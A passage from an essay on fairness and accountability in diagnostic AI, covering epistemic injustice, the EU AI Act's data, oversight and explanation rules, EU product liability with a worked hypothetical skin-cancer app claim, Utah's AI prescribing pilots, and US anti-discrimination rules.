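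Some researchers are trying to measure epistemic injustice itself. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026) proposes a formal test of whether targeted advertising keeps useful concepts from some audiences or repeatedly shows them distorted ones. An advertising system can then choose the most profitable ad allocation that passes the test. Nobody has shown that a similar test would work for diagnosis, but the proposal gives some reason to think such harms can be measured in principle.

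Other harms are hard to detect. The list of injustices in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) includes testimonial smothering, in which people hold back what they know because they expect a hostile response. If a hospital receives no appeals, families may be satisfied or may have given up. Interviews could help distinguish the two, but the people who trust the hospital least may refuse to be interviewed. Similarly, if doctors rarely overrule the software, it may be because the software is right or because they are afraid to contradict it.

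The claim can also mean that counting does not settle whether the authority to diagnose is legitimate, which is the most defensible version of Bennett and Keyes's argument. Even if a hospital published every figure in the table, closed the gaps and heard appeals within two weeks, an autistic person could object that autistic people had no part in deciding what counts as autism, or that nobody should need a diagnosis to get help. A doctor could reply that training and public accountability justify the profession's authority, and that somebody has to decide how to divide a limited budget.

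If specialists often disagree with one another, their training is a weaker justification for their authority to diagnose, and if self-diagnosis is often mistaken, the case for a gatekeeper is stronger. But people who agree on all the facts could still disagree on the moral question of how much say people should have over the categories that others apply to them.

Shah proposes that disabled people take part in developing and deploying the technology and decide what is good for them. That would transfer some authority to them, which no measurement does by itself. It would also require deciding whose voice is legitimate, and Keyes points out that any rule for this will exclude someone. If a company set up a panel of autistic advisers and asked for proof of diagnosis, for example, doctors would determine who was eligible to join.

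## Law: representative data, authority to prescribe and liability for error

Laws can settle some questions that accuracy does not, such as who may overrule diagnostic software and who pays when it is wrong. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act regulates how companies build and sell AI systems, with the strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. A separate product liability directive covers people injured by faulty software. The United States has no comparable federal statute, but Utah has begun to let software prescribe medicines.

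### Representative data under the AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale (Taylor Wessing, *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?*). Industry associations wanted the EU to apply its AI requirements to such products through medical device law alone, and the European Parliament proposed a change in that direction. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, the proposal was rejected in the final compromise, so manufacturers will have to comply with both sets of rules.

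The European Commission's *Article 10* contains the main rule on data. Training and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. Developers must look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. They must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to fill them.

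Besides covering the number of patients from each group, Article 10 requires developers to manage how they label their data and to state their assumptions about what the data measure. The American program that used medical costs as a stand-in for illness relied on such an assumption. The data must also suit the place where customers will use the system, which matters because a model that treats groups equally at one hospital may not do so at another.

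But the article sets no minimum share for any group, does not define "sufficiently" and does not specify whether to use equal error rates or predictive parity. The experiments on chest X-rays suggest that this flexibility is sensible, since the share of women in the training data mattered much less for some diseases than others. However, it also lets a company choose the fairness measure on which its product looks best and argue that it has complied.

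European privacy law restricts the use of information about race or disability that developers need for these checks. Article 10 originally allowed limited use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. A July 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Developers still lack the information where hospitals never recorded it.

The same amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties themselves. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, apply from December 2, 2027. Rules for AI in medical devices and other products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

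### Overruling the software and asking for reasons

The European Commission's *Article 14*, also part of the Act, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds duties for "deployers", the organisations that use a system. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the authorities if it has reason to think the system is dangerous.

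These rules let hospital staff overrule the software, so a patient who disagrees with a result still has to persuade one of them. Being allowed to overrule a result also does little to help a doctor who cannot tell that it is wrong, which may have been the problem for primary-care doctors in the skin disease experiment.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that significantly affect them, including the part AI played, but only for systems "listed in Annex III". Most diagnostic software is high-risk under Annex I because it is a medical device, so the right does not cover it. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them is also limited to Annex III systems.

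| Rule in the AI Act | What it requires | Does it cover software that is high-risk only as a medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Representative data and checks for bias | Yes, from August 2, 2028 |
| Article 14 | A design that lets staff overrule or stop the system | Yes, from August 2, 2028 |
| Article 26, paragraph 11 | Telling people that the system is in use | No |
| Article 86 | Explaining a decision to the person it affects | No |

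Some medical software may qualify by both routes. Annex III includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, and these may also be medical devices, according to draft guidelines described in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. Taylor Wessing gives the example of a mental health app that reads emotions from facial expressions. Autism software that did the same might therefore fall within Article 86, while software that relied on parents' answers to a questionnaire probably would not. A family could have a right to an explanation from one clinic but not from another, even if both diagnoses affected their child in the same way.

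Annex III also lists AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and health services. An applicant who is refused disability payments might therefore get an explanation of that decision, but not of the software's diagnosis on which it was based.

*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, shows that the amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has therefore formally applied since August 2, 2026. But Article 86 depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, and the amendment did postpone those. A patient who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would probably fail.

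Other laws fill part of the gap. European data protection law gives people some rights over decisions that a machine makes alone, but those rights may not cover a diagnosis if a doctor was involved. Anyone can complain to a national regulator that a company has broken the AI Act, but the regulator will not reconsider the diagnosis. Even where Article 86 applies, it entitles a person to reasons but does not oblige anyone to change the decision.

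### What a misdiagnosed patient must prove

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It counts software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any business. It applies to products that go on the market after December 8, 2026, and member states have until December 9 to put it into national law. Many looked likely to be late. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) reported in September that Croatia and Lithuania had adopted their laws and that 12 other countries had drafts. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

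The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires.

In a hypothetical claim, a woman with dark skin shows her family doctor a mole in 2029. The doctor photographs it with an app, which rates it as benign, and sends her home. Fourteen months later, a biopsy shows that the mole is a melanoma. It has spread and needs far more treatment than it would have at the first visit.

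She sues the app's developer. If the company is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or its representative in the EU. Her first difficulty is that the company holds most of the evidence. She makes her claim plausible by giving the court the photograph, the app's result and the biopsy report, so the court orders the company to disclose its test results. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the documents. If the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the app was defective.

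Suppose the documents show that the app detected 45 of 50 cancers on light skin (90%) and 12 of 20 on dark skin (60%). One missed cancer does not prove a defect, because no test finds every cancer. But she can argue that patients with dark skin had a right to expect much better than 60%, or at least a warning. The company may reply that 20 cases are too few to measure sensitivity, but that raises the question of why it tested so few.

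The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Unrepresentative training data could help her win if Article 10 of the AI Act counts as such a rule. The article will apply to medical devices by 2029. A patient whose app went on sale in 2027 would probably have to rely on medical device law instead, so postponing the article may weaken some patients' claims as well as delay the companies' duties.

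Next she has to connect the defect to her injury. The company can argue that even an app that worked equally well on all skin would have missed her cancer. With a sensitivity of 60%, the app misses 40 of every 100 cancers on dark skin. With 90%, it would miss ten. If those ten are among the 40, the defect accounts for

(40 − 10) / 40 = 75%

of the misses, so it probably accounts for hers. If the app's sensitivity on dark skin had been 80%, the same calculation would give (20 − 10) / 20, or 50%, and she might lose in a court that required her to show that the defect was more likely than not the cause.

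The directive makes this step easier in two ways. If she proves a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can try to rebut either presumption. She would still need medical evidence that the 14-month delay worsened her illness.

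Equal error rates could make her claim harder. If the app missed 40% of cancers on all skin tones, the company could point out that it treated everyone alike. She would then have to show that a sensitivity of 60% was too low for any patient, perhaps by comparing the app with rival products or with dermatologists.

The company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This would be difficult here, because researchers have been publishing evidence of poor results on dark skin for years. The company generally cannot escape liability for a defect that arose after sale if the cause was an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within its control. It also cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming her doctor, although she could sue the doctor separately under national law.

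The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A separate limit, usually ten years from when the product went on the market, can run out even if she never learned that her doctor had used an app. The AI Act gives her no right to be told this if the app is high-risk only as a medical device.

The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. A veteran who lost disability payments because of a lung test, or a family refused a visa because of a child's autism diagnosis, would therefore have no claim unless they had also suffered one of these kinds of damage. A correct diagnosis would normally not involve a defect, whatever losses followed from it.

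### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Nolla Health began using AI in Utah to issue new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients pay $4.99 a month, give basic health information and upload photographs of their faces in different lighting, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The software analyses the photographs, recommends a treatment applied to the skin and can send the prescription to a pharmacy. Patients who need other kinds of medicine or don't improve go to one of the company's clinicians.

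*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of decreasing human review. Doctors check every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. They then review prescriptions after the software has issued them, up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that. KSL instead reports that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients.

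Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes specified state rules for Nolla for 12 months and leaves other federal and state law in force. Although the agreement states that it is not an endorsement, it gives a company's software the power that matters most in practice to a patient with acne, which is to prescribe medicine that a pharmacist can dispense.

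Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested the software on more than 10,000 cases, but KSL's report does not break them down by skin tone. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, described monthly reports covering "things like" the number of patients and their outcomes, and did not mention results by group. The agreement lets the company share patient data with the state and approved auditors for statistical checks, with names removed for outside validation, so the state could examine results by skin tone.

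It has good reason to do so. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, and acne treatments that irritate the skin can leave dark patches. The first stage of review is too small to show much about how well the software serves patients with dark skin. If they make up 5% of Nolla's patients, the first 100 will include about five of them. Even if the software chose an unsuitable treatment for one in five such patients, there would be about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) that all five received a suitable one. The first 500 patients would include about 25 with dark skin, enough to reveal a very large problem but not to measure a moderate one.

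The agreement makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating its system, and the company's terms of service may not exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the software's output. The agreement also preserves most legal remedies for people who suffer physical harm, except where those remedies conflict with the relief it grants. A patient harmed by a prescription still needs a legal basis for a claim. American malpractice claims usually depend on whether a doctor met the standards of the profession, but after the first stage no doctor approves the prescription in advance. American courts have also disagreed about when software counts as a product.

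An earlier pilot in Utah dealt with this problem through insurance. Doctronic, which has used AI to renew existing prescriptions there since January 2026, has a malpractice policy that holds the software to the same level of responsibility as a doctor, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (2026). Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If Nolla also sampled 10% and issued 200 prescriptions a week, its doctors would review about 20, perhaps one of them for a patient with dark skin.

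A Nolla patient who disagrees with the software can speak to one of the company's clinicians by phone or video at any hour. This is quicker than most complaints procedures, but the clinician works for the company whose software made the decision. Patients can also have Nolla send their data to someone else, such as an independent doctor. For most people with acne, this kind of second opinion is probably enough. But Fadul also hopes to offer the service to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in radiology and in treating urinary infections and influenza, where mistakes could be much more serious.

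In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter strongly recommending that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot. They argued that the board was best placed to judge whether renewing a prescription met the standard of care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which praised the members' expertise. By October the state had added three more pilots to the wider programme, for acne, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Boyd told KSL that board members had been involved in developing the acne pilot.

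The dispute was between two public bodies and a company. Patients can decline to use the service, but the company and the state agencies can amend the service's safety plan without consulting patients.

### American federal rules

In the United States, the FDA reviews medical devices before sale, and the federal health department's civil rights rules apply to the hospitals and clinics that use them.

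In draft guidance on AI in medical devices published in January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers describe how well their data represent the intended patients and report performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. Even final FDA guidance is not binding, though a company that ignores it risks a slower review. When a developer does give the FDA results by group, they may never appear in the public summary.

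The main anti-discrimination law is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the health department issued a rule under Section 1557 that forbids hospitals to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", whether or not the tools use AI. From May 2025 the rule also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

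A lung function equation that asks for the patient's race clearly falls under this duty. A chest X-ray model is a harder case because its only input is an image. A hospital searching for tools with a "race" or "sex" field could overlook it, even though some models can detect both from the image. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a patient would first have to discover the problem.

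Enforcement is also uncertain. Most unequal errors in diagnostic software are unintentional, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination. A hospital may therefore have a legal duty to look for biased tools but little reason to fear a federal investigation if it does not.

### Who should have the duty

There is a strong case for making developers responsible, because they choose the training data and know the test results, which doctors and patients usually cannot see, and they can correct a fault for every hospital at once. The main argument against this is that developers may protect themselves by narrowing the product's stated purpose. A company that fears lawsuits over missed cancers could declare its app unsuitable for dark skin, which would be honest but would leave patients with dark skin without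 the help that others get.

Liability also gives developers an incentive only if injured people sue. Suppose new data would cost a company €2 million and prevent 30 injuries, each worth €200,000 in compensation. If all 30 people would otherwise claim, the company saves €4 million by collecting the data. If only six would, it expects to pay €1.2 million, which is less than the data would cost. Groups whose members cannot afford lawyers, or do not know that software played a part in their care, would have the least protection. A direct duty like Article 10 avoids this problem because it relies on regulators checking rather than on patients suing.

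Clinicians examine the patient and are often the last people who can stop a mistake. Holding them responsible gives them a reason to think before accepting a result. But a family doctor cannot work out a model's sensitivity on dark skin from a single patient. If the law punishes doctors more readily for ignoring software than for following it, they will defer to it even when the patient's account gives them reason to doubt it. If the law punishes them more readily for following it, they may ignore useful advice. It seems fairer to hold them responsible for unreasonable decisions, such as using an app on patients for whom it is not recommended in its instructions, than for faults they could not detect.

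Hospitals and other health systems choose which software to buy, decide how staff use it and hold the records needed to check its results. They can also pay for second opinions. Smaller ones see too few patients from some groups to measure error rates for those groups, so they would need to pool their results. European law may discourage hospitals from improving the software themselves. If a hospital retrains a model on its own patients' data without the manufacturer's agreement, and this changes the model's performance and risks in ways the manufacturer had not planned for, the liability directive may treat the hospital as a manufacturer. Lawmakers could make hospitals less reluctant by requiring manufacturers to offer a supported way to retrain their models with local data.

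The law can divide duties by what each party controls. Developers would answer for the data and for publishing results by group, and hospitals for local checks and prompt second opinions. An injured patient should not have to work out which of them was at fault before getting compensation. The European directive partly achieves this by letting the patient recover the full amount from the manufacturer even if a doctor also made a mistake. But compensation may arrive years after an injury that a free second opinion within a week could have prevented.
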